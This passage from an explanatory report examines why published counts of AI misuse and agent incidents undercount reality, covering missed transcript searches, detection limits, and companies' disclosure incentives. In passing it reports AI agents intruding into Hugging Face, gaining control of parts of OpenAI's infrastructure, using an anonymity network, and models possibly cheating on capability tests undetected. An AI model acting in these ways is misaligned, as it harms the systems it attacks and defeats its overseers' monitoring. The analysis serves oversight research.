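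Searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful rate, because many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

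For misuse, the number of published cases depends on at least four things:

published cases = attempts × (share that get past the safeguards) × (share of those that the company detects) × (share of those that it publishes).

Suppose there are 1,000 misuse attempts and safeguards stop 900. The company detects 20 of the remaining 100 and publishes half of those, or 10 cases. If better safeguards stopped 950 attempts and better monitoring detected 20 of the remaining 50, the company would still publish 10 cases, even though successful misuse had halved.

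Attempts that refusals stopped are even harder to count. Someone who stops after a refusal may leave only a short conversation that looks like curiosity. If they switch to another company's model and succeed, the first company's records won't show it. To estimate how much harm refusals prevented, researchers would need to know what refused users did next and what they could have done with the model's help.

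Detected cases are probably the more conspicuous ones. GTG-1002 sent requests faster than a person could, and AISI's alarm went off because an agent had used an anonymity network. The agents at Hugging Face performed about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Slower or quieter activity would be easier to miss. AISI's work on cheating has a similar limit. It reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability tests, but it can say only that, as far as it knows, no model cheated undetected.

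Developers also mostly see what happens on their own services. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, and the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with it on their own computers. A company with good investigators could therefore appear to have the most misused model simply because it finds and reports more cases.

Companies then decide what to publish. Reporting a disrupted attack can warn others and show that a company's monitoring works, but reporting that its own agents attacked someone is embarrassing and may create legal trouble. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion only a day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and it would have been easier to keep quiet about an attack that the victim hadn't noticed.

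Independent investigations can help, but their scope matters. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI studying the intrusion. Redwood Research (2026) published the full report under the same title as Greenblatt's summary. It covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the start of the message board in May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report describes both. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, and access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.
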